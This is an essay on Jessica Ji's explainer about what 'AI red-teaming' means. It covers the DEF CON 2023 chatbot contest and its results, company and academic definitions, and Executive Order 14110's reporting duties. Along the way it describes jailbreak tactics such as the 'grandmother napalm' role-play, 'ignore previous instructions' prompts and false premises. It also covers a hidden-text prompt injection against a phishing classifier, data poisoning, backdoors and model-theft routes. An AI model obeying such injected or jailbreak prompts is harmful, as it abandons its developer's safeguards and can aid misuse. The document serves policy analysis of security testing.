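# Jessica Ji's "What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?" and the dispute over the term

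## The 2023 explainer and the hacking contest behind it

Red-teaming means testing an organisation's defences by attacking its networks, software or buildings as a real attacker would. AI companies, researchers and governments now use the same word for tests of AI systems, especially chatbots, where the "attack" is often just a typed message. People disagree about whether the two activities should share a name. This matters in practice because the work needed to comply with a rule that requires red-teaming is very different depending on what the word covers.

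Jessica Ji's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) is an explainer of about 1,100 words on this problem. Ji works on the CyberAI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's biography, she was previously a software engineer at the travel company Expedia Group and holds degrees in computer science and security studies. She writes for people who make or follow policy. The explainer closes with advice for regulators, and in comments to the US standards agency NIST, CSET (2024) describes its work as nonpartisan analysis for "the policy community".

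The explainer dates from the autumn of 2023. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) places it after that August's DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. The exact day is uncertain. Ji never mentions President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, and she addresses regulators who were still "looking into proposing testing requirements", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the piece came before the order.

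### Where the word came from

According to Ji, Cold War military simulations made the term popular in the United States. Red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home team. Security professionals then adopted the colours, calling people who try to get into a building or computer network red-teamers and those who try to keep them out blue-teamers. The AI community borrowed the term from cybersecurity.

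*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a longer history that agrees with Ji's on the main points. It cites Zenko and Abbass, who trace the idea back hundreds of years to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was formally using the term "red team" for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour.

The two accounts agree less on cybersecurity. Ji describes a red-teamer as someone who breaks into a system, or simulates damage to it, in a way that emulates an actual attack. Feffer and colleagues separate red-teaming from penetration testing, in which hired experts actively look for vulnerabilities in a computer system. They say the red team's distinctive job is to model an adversary and map the weaknesses that adversary could use. Ji doesn't make this distinction, and her description would cover much penetration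 testing. So the older sense of the term was already somewhat loose. Critics who say AI developers have departed from it need to specify which part the developers dropped. For Ji, the important part is the emulation of a real attack.

### Language models, guardrails and prompt hacking

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the user types a message, called a prompt, and the model generates a reply. Without further training, a language model will continue almost any text, including hate speech or instructions for a crime. Developers therefore add guardrails, which restrict what the model will output or do. They may train the model further to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions that users don't see, or run separate filters over the prompts and replies.

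Guardrails have to work however a person phrases a request. Prompt hacking, also called jailbreaking, means writing inputs that get a language model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. One well-known trick, which Axios recounts in *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), was to have ChatGPT play the user's dead grandmother, a chemical engineer, who would then share the ingredients of napalm. Another was to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Neither trick takes any programming, and Ji points out that this is much of the appeal, since people who can't see the inner workings of a model can still explore it by experimenting with prompts.

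She also distinguishes AI safety from AI security. She uses "safety" to mean reducing harm from the misuse or malfunction of an AI system, such as a chatbot producing hate speech. "Security" means defending the system against malicious actors, such as a thief who copies the model from its developer's servers. Her brief definitions overlap, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot to make a weapon is both misusing it and acting maliciously. Ji places prompt hacking mostly under safety.

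### The Generative Red Team Challenge

A public contest at DEF CON in August 2023, the Generative Red Team Challenge, prompted the explainer. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls setting up an image generator at the 2022 conference and watching people enjoy breaking it. Members of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that runs events at DEF CON, then began to plan a contest around image models. They later switched from images to text, partly because a disturbing picture affects people more than a disturbing paragraph.

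The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 nearly ended the project. Users were publishing hundreds of jailbreaks, the companies felt under attack, and hackers offering to find more faults seemed to them like part of the problem. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, then took up the idea and helped stage a trial at the South by Southwest festival in March. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence later that year, led the design of the challenges.

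Ji writes that the White House "co-hosted" the event, which slightly overstates its role in running it. Alan Mislove, then an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, named AI Village, SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and their partners as the organisers. His office had supplied technical expertise for the design, and the administration had announced the event in May. The announcement mattered a great deal because, as AI Village's organiser explains, it meant that agreement had to come from the highest level of each company, and the companies did agree.

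Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers described the format in a Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants sat at 156 secured laptops over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, without knowing which company's model was answering. Judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

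The organisers listed the challenges in a slide deck, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. In some, participants had to get the model to make plain errors, such as giving a wrong answer to a sum or confidently describing a mountain range that doesn't exist. In others, they had to get it to produce harmful content, such as a claim that one group of people is worth less than another, a defence of child marriage, or instructions for secretly following someone. A few were closer to security tests. In one, the participant had to extract a hidden (and fake) credit card number. In another, the model played the systems administrator of an invented firm called AcmeCo, and the participant played an employee seeking administrator rights. The participant had to persuade the model to grant them, because the rules forbade prompt injection, a family of tricks that includes telling a model to ignore its instructions.

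### Reading the results

The slide deck records 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, including both the participants' questions and the models' replies. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. ITPro Today's article on the results calls the 2,702 "submissions", but they are only the accepted ones. Axios gives the same number as 15.5% of conversations, which matches 2,702 out of 17,469.

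The organisers' later transparency report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists the same number of participants and "over 17,000 conversations". Some of the rates in the earlier slides are less reliable than the totals. The slides list an acceptance rate of 45.39% and 3.82 conversations per participant, but the totals give 42.3% and 7.8. The organisers may have excluded some ungraded or duplicate entries when they calculated these rates.

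Acceptance rates varied widely between challenges. The table combines conversation counts from the slides with the rates ITPro Today took from the transparency report.

| Challenge | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty maths | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| Hidden credit card number | 2,350 | more than half |
| Administrator rights at AcmeCo | 1,378 | more than half |
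| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The 76% in the top line measures how often graders agreed with participants who already thought they had succeeded, not how often the models got their sums wrong. The organisers defined a submission as a conversation that a participant sent in "once they believe they have successfully completed a challenge", so conversations in which the model kept giving correct answers mostly never reached a grader.

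Across the whole contest, participants submitted about 37% of their conversations. If they submitted the same share of the 1,668 faulty-maths conversations, they would have made about 610 submissions, of which some 460 would have succeeded. That would be a success rate of 28% among conversations, compared with 76% among submissions. The share submitted for faulty maths could have been higher or lower, since people may have submitted more readily when the challenge was easy.

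The choice of denominator also changes the success rate for the contest as a whole. The 2,702 successes are 42% of submissions and 15.5% of conversations. If half of the messages were replies from the models, they are about 3% of replies. This last figure is only a guide, since one successful conversation could contain several bad replies, and some bad replies will have gone unsubmitted.

None of these rates, even the lowest, shows how often the models fail in ordinary use. The participants were competing for a prize by trying to make the models fail, and they could keep pushing within a conversation until they succeeded. They also chose some challenges far more often than others, with more than twelve times as many conversations about the credit card as about overcorrection. The report team wrote in OODA Loop that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while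 others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. The data didn't label which was which, and an average across such different models doesn't describe any one of them.

At a trial run at Howard University in July, the organiser who wrote AI Village's account could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that a final grade needed more than one person. Deciding whether a reply stereotypes a group takes more judgement than marking a wrong sum, so the gap between a 24% acceptance rate on one challenge and a 76% rate on another may partly reflect how strict the graders could be.

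Despite those limits, the contest produced useful findings about tactics. Axios reported that telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Prompts that began "You are a", which usually open a role-play, succeeded in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts. False premises worked better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot accepted the claim and described the country's large ore reserves. ITPro Today concluded that the chatbots were "rather hard to trick" into breaking their rules but easy to lead into inaccuracy. Axios, writing about the same report, said the people evading the guardrails were winning. ITPro Today's reading fits the data better, because the 2,702 successes include wrong sums and invented mountains, errors that don't require getting past a guardrail.

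An NPR report on the site of Michigan Public (2023) observed that the contest was based on the cybersecurity practice of red-teaming, but that the competitors used words instead of a hacker's usual code and hardware. Some of them also had aims very different from those of an intruder testing a network. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant named Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in Oklahoma could use the chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, a question a school might well want answered.

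The event's name nonetheless implied that anyone who typed questions to a chatbot for 50 minutes was a red-teamer. The following week, in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) took the event as a sign of enthusiasm for red-teaming as a way to reduce the harms of generative AI. Ji supported the contest as public education, but she noted that even some of its organisers had acknowledged that their use of the term was ambiguous.

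## Three meanings of AI red-teaming and Ji's argument

In her CSET explainer, Ji discusses three overlapping practices that people have called AI red-teaming: prompt hacking, security testing, and AI testing as a whole. She doesn't present them as a taxonomy, but her argument is easier to follow if the reader distinguishes them by what the tester attacks, how, and what kind of failure the test reveals.

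### What each practice tests

Prompt hacking targets a language model's replies, so the failures it finds are things the model writes, such as abuse or false statements. When a company organises this work to find faults, it is doing prompt-based adversarial testing, the most common meaning of "AI red-teaming". This testing usually takes many attempts. Microsoft pointed out in a 2023 account of its own red team that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If a prompt gets past the guardrails once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries it 100 times still has only a 63% chance of seeing the fault.

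Security testing covers the model and the software around it. The tester tries whatever a real attacker might try, which may involve no prompts. Ji mentions stealing the model, stealing data through a third-party plugin (an add-on that connects a chatbot to other services), adversarial attacks and data poisoning.

*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), a Google report that Ji cites, gives worked examples of attacks on AI models. To steal a model, an attacker could send a phishing email to an engineer, use that foothold to reach a colleague who has access to the model, and copy the file. A slower way is to send the model many queries and train a new model on the answers. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the model's training data. If a model grades essays, someone could insert the word "Serendipity" into all the top-graded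 essays it trains on, and the model would learn to reward the word. A backdoor has the same effect, but the attacker alters the model directly, for instance by giving it a few extra rounds of training. With an adversarial example, the attacker changes only the input. A person might add faint noise to a photo of themselves so that an image model mistakes them for a celebrity.

AI testing includes both of these practices and much more. A developer might measure a model's accuracy on data it hasn't seen, compare its error rates for different groups of people, or check whether its performance drops after release. None of these tests requires anyone to play an attacker, and many of the failures are unintended.

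The line between prompt hacking and security testing is blurry, because an attacker can use a prompt to commit an ordinary crime. Fabian and Crisp imagine an email service that uses a language model to label each message as phishing or legitimate. A phisher adds a paragraph in white text, invisible to the recipient, that tells the model to label the email legitimate. The phisher has only written a prompt, but it defeats a security filter. The distinction therefore depends on what the tester was trying to achieve as well as on whether they used a prompt.

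### A bank with two models

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. One is a chatbot that can look up customers' records. The other scores loan applicants from their income, debts and repayment history, and takes no prompts.

The chatbot might insult a customer. Prompt-based adversarial testing is good at finding this failure, since testers can try role-plays, provocations and false premises until the model writes something abusive. Staff might also find it by reading a sample of ordinary conversations.

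A thief might use the chatbot to get other people's records. A tester would start by asking it for another customer's balance, and if the chatbot provides it, the tester has found the flaw through prompting alone. But if the chatbot's guardrails make it refuse, the software behind it might still have permission to read every record in the database. A thief who breaks into that software can bypass the model. Only a security test that includes the software would find this flaw, and fixing it requires restricting the software's permissions, not changing the model's behavior.

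Someone might also poison the loan data by adding false records in which borrowers with a certain unusual employer always repay. The scoring model would then favour applicants who list that employer. Fabian and Crisp cite research suggesting that control of 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to poison a model. That would be 100 records in a file of a million past loans, although their example is text from the internet, and the proportion for loan records could be quite different. A security tester could show that an outsider can alter the file, but the bank would need to audit the data to find out whether anyone has done so.

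Finally, the loan scores might be biased even without an attacker. If the bank rarely lent to people in one district, the model will have learned little about who repays there. A single rejection can't prove bias, so a tester has to compare scores and repayment for large numbers of similar applicants from different districts. This is statistical work, and skill at jailbreaking or burglary would be of little help.

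| Failure | Prompting the chatbot | Security testing | Other AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply | Likely to find it | Unlikely to find it | May find it in ordinary conversations |
| Stolen customer records | Finds it only if the chatbot hands them over | Likely to find how a thief could get in | Unlikely to find it |
| Poisoned loan data | Cannot find it | Can show that tampering is possible | Can find false records in an audit |
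| Biased loan scores | Cannot find it | Unlikely to find it | Likely to find it |

### The argument step by step

Ji's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In cybersecurity, red-teaming implies emulating an actual attack.
2. In AI, people have come to use the word mainly for prompting. Her evidence is the DEF CON contest and the publicity around the expert "red teams" that tested OpenAI's GPT-4.
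3. This meaning leaves out AI systems that aren't language models, and it gives more attention to safety than to security.
4. Companies define red-teaming in different ways, and some have far less money and cybersecurity talent to put into it.
5. So the fact that a company has red-teamed a model doesn't show that the model is both safe and secure.
6. A law that requires red-teaming without a common definition would therefore be "wide open for interpretation".

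Ji's claim that usage has narrowed to prompting has the weakest support. One contest and some announcements can show that the narrow meaning was prominent, but not how common it was. Thacker's October 2023 post, *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, provides a little outside evidence for her claim. He listed the common meanings of terms in the field and defined AI red-teaming as testing models for safety, with model theft and data poisoning under a separate heading, "AI Model Security". But he also complained that "AI red teaming" means different things to different people, which is closer to Ji's conclusion than to her claim about narrowing.

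Ji's argument requires only that the meanings of "red-teaming" differ enough to change the work a company does. It doesn't depend on the term having narrowed. If half the industry meant prompting and the other half meant a full simulated break-in, a buyer who heard that a model had passed red-teaming would be just as badly informed, and a legal requirement would be just as vague.

The contrast between prompting and a real attack is also problematic. Ji reports that some experts consider prompt hacking more like boundary or stress testing, in which engineers push software past its normal limits to see where it breaks. This is fair for much of the DEF CON contest. But someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will type prompts, and a tester who copies that person's methods and aims is emulating an actual attack, even without writing code. A stronger complaint is that many prompt tests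 aren't modeled on any particular attacker.

Ji's argument is stronger on the threats that prompting misses. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours through third-party business software (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The agents did not get in through Anthropic's Claude model, so testers could have prompted Claude extensively without finding this route.

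### What Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote

Ji points to accounts that the three companies published in 2023 as a good start on transparency. She is right that all three cover more than prompts, but their definitions of red-teaming differ more than her short summary suggests.

Fabian and Crisp, of Google, list six kinds of attack: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning, and theft of the model. Ji describes this range correctly, but she doesn't mention that Google had already made almost the distinction she wanted, which would have helped her argument. Fabian and Crisp use "red teaming" for an end-to-end simulation in which the team plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario. They say people often use "adversarial testing" to mean searching for prompts that lead to bad results, and they think a product's engineers should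 do much of this themselves. Under these definitions, most of the DEF CON contest was adversarial testing.

They also expect most attacks on AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, and they tell companies to keep their traditional red teams. Some of the six attacks require access to internal systems, so only a malicious insider or someone who has already broken into the network could carry them out. A team that tests only through the chat window can't simulate these attacks. In a later account, Google Cloud lists the same six attacks and notes that AI agents make attractive targets because they hold sensitive information and can do things like unlock a front door.

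NVIDIA's framework covers a model's life from the first planning meetings through data collection, training and deployment to retirement. Testers look for ordinary software flaws, weaknesses specific to models (such as poisoning), and "harm and abuse", which includes bias. Ji calls this NVIDIA's red-teaming approach and mentions its tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario such as a stranger changing files in a public folder of models. But NVIDIA says the framework isn't specific to red-teaming, which it calls "a small part" of a working security programme. This supports Ji's view that red-teaming is only one piece of testing, but it also means the breadth she admires belongs partly to the wider programme.

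Microsoft uses the term most loosely of the three. It calls AI red-teaming an "umbrella term" for probing both security and what it calls responsible AI, which concerns harmful output such as stereotyping and glorification of violence. Its team tests models on their own as well as finished applications. For the Bing chatbot, it examined both what an attacker could do and what went wrong in normal conversations with regular users. Microsoft acknowledges that this departs from traditional red-teaming, which mostly considers malicious adversaries.

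The work the bank got would depend on which company's definition its red team followed. A Google-style team would choose an attacker to imitate, perhaps a fraudster after customer records, and try to reach the records by any route. A Microsoft-style team would do some of that and also check whether the chatbot stereotypes customers who are only asking about a mortgage. Both could truthfully report that they had red-teamed the system. Google and Microsoft are also among the richest technology companies in the world, and a bank that buys its chatbot from a small supplier may get neither kind of testing.

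### Broader targets, one phase of testing

Ji asks for "a broader and more inclusive definition" of red-teaming. A few paragraphs later she says people use the word for all kinds of AI testing, often misleadingly. At first sight, she seems to want the term to be both broader and narrower.

Ji most likely wants red-teamers to attack more systems in more ways, while red-teaming stays "a single phase" of a larger process. At the bank, the red team would attack the loan-scoring model as well as the chatbot, and would try theft and poisoning as well as jailbreaks. Other testers would run the routine accuracy checks and compare loan scores between districts, before and after the attack.

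This reading resolves most of the tension, but not all of it. Ji wants a definition that accounts for safety as well as security, and her idea of safety includes harm from malfunction. A biased loan score is a malfunction that can happen without an attacker. If red-teaming covers every malfunction, little testing is left for the other phases, which she never lists. She could have avoided this problem by limiting red-teaming to failures that an adversary could provoke or exploit, which would fit her emphasis on cybersecurity, but she doesn't state that limit. She makes a good case that people need a shared definition but doesn't supply one, and at one point she wonders whether red-teaming is the right term for AI at all.

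### Rival definitions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, defines red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Identifying infrastructural threats includes much of the security work that Ji found missing from the narrow usage. The Forum also says that red-teaming often covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as outputs.

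The four case studies that follow the definition are much narrower. For Bing, Microsoft had more than 20 experts probe the GPT-4 model, and then more than 50 probe the chatbot built on it. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind had one language model write about 500,000 questions for another, and an automatic scorer picked out the offensive answers. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum doesn't describe anyone trying to steal a model or break into a network in any of the four. Companies may be less willing to publish that kind of work, so the case studies prove little about what they do in private. They still support Ji's claim about narrowing better than the evidence she gave, because they are the companies' own examples of a practice they had just defined broadly.

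The Anthropic case also adds details missing from Ji's explainer. The experts were trying to measure what the model could do for a determined attacker, which is separate from testing whether its guardrails held. They used a version without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and Anthropic taught them to jailbreak it. One alarming reply wasn't enough, since a real attacker would need accurate help with many tasks in a row.

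Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) go further in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper mostly from Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and that the two professions should merge. They say attackers will exploit weaknesses in either the AI or the ordinary software, whichever is easier. They treat emulating an attacker as the defining feature of red-teaming, and argue that a team that tests only the AI or only the software fails to do this.

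Their evidence that the professions are now separate comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement beforehand, scanning for weaknesses, analysing them, or exploiting ordinary software. The review covers only published research, however, and Google and NVIDIA both describe teams that combine AI and cyber skills.

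Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams borrow two habits in particular. One is to write an explicit threat model, a statement of who might attack, how and why. Without one, testers can spend weeks on a jailbreak that yields information anyone could find with a web search. The other is to agree with the system's owner on rules of engagement, which cover what the team may attack and how it will report its findings.

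Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software, and that making it fit cybersecurity's framework during a period of rapid change will hold testers back. One difference is that programmers can often fix an ordinary bug with a small change to the code, while researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress towards a fix. Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity also has flaws with no general fix, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that the industry manages with layers of safeguards. They argue that AI's vulnerabilities don't differ in kind from those of other software, even if the systems do.

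That answer works well for the bank's stolen records and poisoned data, but less well for the biased loan scores, where there is no adversary to emulate. The paper covers harms to society and suggests that red teams consult psychologists, sociologists and other experts about them. But even with their advice, the bias is still an unintended statistical error rather than an attack. Someone who accepts the merger can still think the bank should look for bias by other means, which Ji's "single phase" allows.

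By contrast, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue for a broader meaning. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, which the military used to challenge its own plans, and they think both cybersecurity and AI have reduced it to breaking things. They would have red teams examine an AI system in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Testing of the model itself would continue alongside this work as a smaller activity.

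At the bank, such a team would start before development began, by asking whether a chatbot needs access to customer records. Later it would ask whether the loan data underrepresent some applicants, whether the scores become less accurate as the economy changes, and what happens to old records when the bank shuts the system down. The team could catch all four of the bank's failures this way, and might prevent one of them by asking about access early.

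The drawback is that the term no longer has clear limits. Majumdar and colleagues agree with Ji that red-teaming is a subset of AI testing, yet their seven stages cover data quality, fairness, monitoring and the reasons for building the system at all, so it's hard to think of a test they would exclude. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI, since AI systems behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. Their list would make a good plan for all of the bank's testing, but a regulation that used it to define red-teaming would bring back the vagueness that worried Ji.

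A more modest remedy is to keep the word and always say which kind of red-teaming is meant. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from 2025, divides the red-teaming of language models into security red-teaming and content-based red-teaming, and warns that audiences often assume different meanings. The division depends on what goes wrong, so a prompt counts as a security matter if it makes the bank's chatbot leak records and a content matter if it makes the chatbot abusive. This deals with the overlap between prompt hacking and security testing. The division wouldn't help with the biased loan scores, because the definition is for language models and its content-based half concerns unwanted behaviour "under adversarial manipulation".

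## Red-teaming as a term in government policy

When Ji published her explainer, several leading AI companies had already promised the US government that they would red-team their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, from July 2023, lists this promise first among eight voluntary commitments but doesn't define red-teaming.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

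Companies agreed to both internal and external red-teaming, and to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or obtain
- whether it helps people find and exploit flaws in software
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical ones
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

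The first four concern dangerous things a model might do or help someone else do. A tester can look for these by giving the model a hard task and seeing how far it gets. Finding bias usually takes statistical work, as with the bank's loan scores. The companies' promise to red-team therefore covered at least two kinds of work.

The commitments cover model theft under a separate heading, "Security". The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would want to copy. They would limit access to staff who need it and set up a programme to detect insider threats. They didn't promise to test these defences by trying to steal the weights. Google's red team counts theft among its attacks, but a company could keep the red-teaming commitment without attempting it. Ji complained about this gap, although she didn't cite the commitments.

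The wording also leaves unclear whether "red-teaming" and "adversarial testing" mean the same thing. The companies promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" and, in a later commitment, to publish the results of "adversarial testing". If the terms mean different things, a company could describe how it red-teams without publishing what it finds.

The White House commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The document also describes safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which may be why its drafters did not define red-teaming.

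### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI red-teaming in section 3(d). The definition begins with "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

"Structured" rules out casual experimentation with a chatbot but not much else, since the order doesn't specify how much structure a test needs. The DEF CON contest would have qualified because it had written challenges, a time limit and graders. "Flaws" is also broad. It covers more than vulnerabilities, which in security are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and includes errors such as a wrong sum even if nobody could exploit them.

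Section 3(e) defines an AI system as any software, hardware, tool or other system that runs at least partly on AI. That includes the bank's loan-scoring model, and probably the software linking its chatbot to customer records. The definition reaches well beyond language models, as Ji wanted.

Under the first sentence, the testing is "often" in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers, but need not be. A test of a product already in public use therefore still counts, as does a test by an outsider the developer did not invite.

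In the second sentence, red-teaming is "most often" the work of dedicated teams that "adopt adversarial methods". "Most often" is the most important hedge because it makes adversarial methods typical rather than required, so a statistician comparing error rates can also count as a red-teamer.

The sentence ends with examples of what testers might find: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The words "such as" leave the list open, and "limitations" could mean almost anything, including a chatbot's weaker performance in Welsh.

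Under the order, red-teaming only has to be an organised search for faults in something that uses AI. Emulating a real attack, the part that mattered most to Ji, is optional.

### Who had to report, and what

The definition mattered because the order attached two duties to the term. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST, the standards agency, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines for AI red-teaming. Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required the Secretary of Commerce to make certain developers report their results in red-team tests based on those guidelines. The Secretary had 90 days to impose this requirement, so it was due about six months before the guidelines.

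Until NIST issued its guidance, developers had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on an interim list of four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to get, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They also had to describe their safety measures. The list resembles the five areas in the July commitments but leaves out bias, chemical weapons and radiological weapons.

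The developer had to report "any" such testing it "has conducted", but this duty did not require it to carry out tests. A company that had never tested for self-replication would have had no results to report on that subject.

The duty also applied to few companies. It covered developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the threshold was more than 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order separately required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, and longer in practice because real clusters run below that speed.

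The bank's loan-scoring model would fall far below that threshold. The order defined red-teaming very broadly but imposed a reporting duty on only a few developers.

### Three filings

Suppose a developer has trained a model above the threshold. In March 2024, before NIST's guidance is due, it sends the government three reports and labels all of them "red-teaming".

The first describes a jailbreak exercise. Thirty testers spent two weeks trying to make the chatbot insult people, and a few biologists tried to get its help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The whole exercise meets the definition in section 3(d), but only the biologists' results fall under the interim list, which doesn't include insults.

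The second describes a network intrusion test in which hired hackers sent a phishing email to an engineer, moved through the company's network and copied the model's weights. A cybersecurity professional would recognise this as red-teaming more readily than either of the other two, but it fits the definition least well. The hackers found a vulnerability in the "AI system" only if that term includes the servers that store and run the model. Otherwise, they found one in an ordinary office network.

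The interim list is unclear here too. "Discovery of software vulnerabilities" could describe what the hackers did, but it more likely refers to the model's ability to hack, since the July commitments have a similar item about how AI systems can aid hacking. The order also separately required developers to report the measures that protect training and model weights. The developer could reasonably report the intrusion test as red-teaming, mention it when reporting those measures, or leave it out and only describe its defences.

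The third report is a bias audit. Statisticians gave the model thousands of pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name and compared its ratings, without anyone playing an attacker. The audit still meets the definition in section 3(d) because it was an organised search for discriminatory outputs, which the definition gives as an example of a flaw. The report doesn't answer any of the questions on the interim list.

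| Filing | Meets section 3(d)? | Answers the interim list? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak exercise | Yes | Only the work on the pathogen |
| Network intrusion test | Depends on where the "AI system" ends | Probably not |
| Bias audit | Yes | No |

Ji warned in her CSET explainer that a testing requirement without a common definition would be open to interpretation. The example supports her worry but casts some doubt on whether a common definition would solve the problem, since the order had one and a developer could still have called three very different pieces of work red-teaming. The interim list narrowed the options more because it named the dangers the government wanted to hear about.

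Even the list set no minimum for the number of testers, their expertise or the time they spent. A developer could have had biologists ask the model a few questions over one afternoon and reported that as its testing on biological weapons.

### The umbrella and the people under it

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law soon after the order, reached a similar view. They pointed out that the order's definition, unlike traditional ones, wasn't limited to security and didn't necessarily require an attack, so red-teaming had become "an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests". Microsoft had used the same phrase approvingly to describe its own practice.

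They objected to calling all these tests red-teaming, though not to running them. Traditional red-teaming shouldn't replace penetration testing, automated scanning, or bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), because each works differently. If all of them count as red-teaming, a company can run only the cheapest and claim to have complied with the rule.

Geiger belonged to the Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts that wants better legal conditions for security testing. In its own comments to NIST, the council argued that testing should be only one part of a programme that also includes risk assessment and plans for responding to incidents. Ji similarly describes red-teaming as "a single phase".

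Geiger and Chopra also raised a legal problem that Ji's explainer doesn't discuss. Two US laws give independent security researchers some protection, but it wasn't clear that either would help someone who got around a chatbot's guardrails to show that it discriminates. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, exempts good-faith security research. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields some sharing of information from liability.

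A researcher who did this methodically would have been red-teaming under section 3(d), even without the developer's cooperation, but that wouldn't have made the work "security research" under an older statute. The broad definition officially recognized this kind of testing but gave testers no legal protection. Geiger and Chopra wanted agencies to clarify the existing protections and extend them where necessary.

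The problem outlasted the order. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They wrote that Congress had encouraged protections for security research, but not yet for AI safety research.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a standard agreement that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. The agreement helps researchers only where an organisation has adopted it. Later that year the Hacking Policy Council again called for protection of legitimate security research, this time in a request to a new task force on AI.

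### Would a tighter definition have helped?

Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, welcomed the order's emphasis on red-teaming but feared the practice could become a rubber stamp. Fazelpour was then a visiting fellow at NIST, which was due to write the guidelines. The three asked who chooses the targets of a test, who is on the red team, and who decides whether an attack succeeded.

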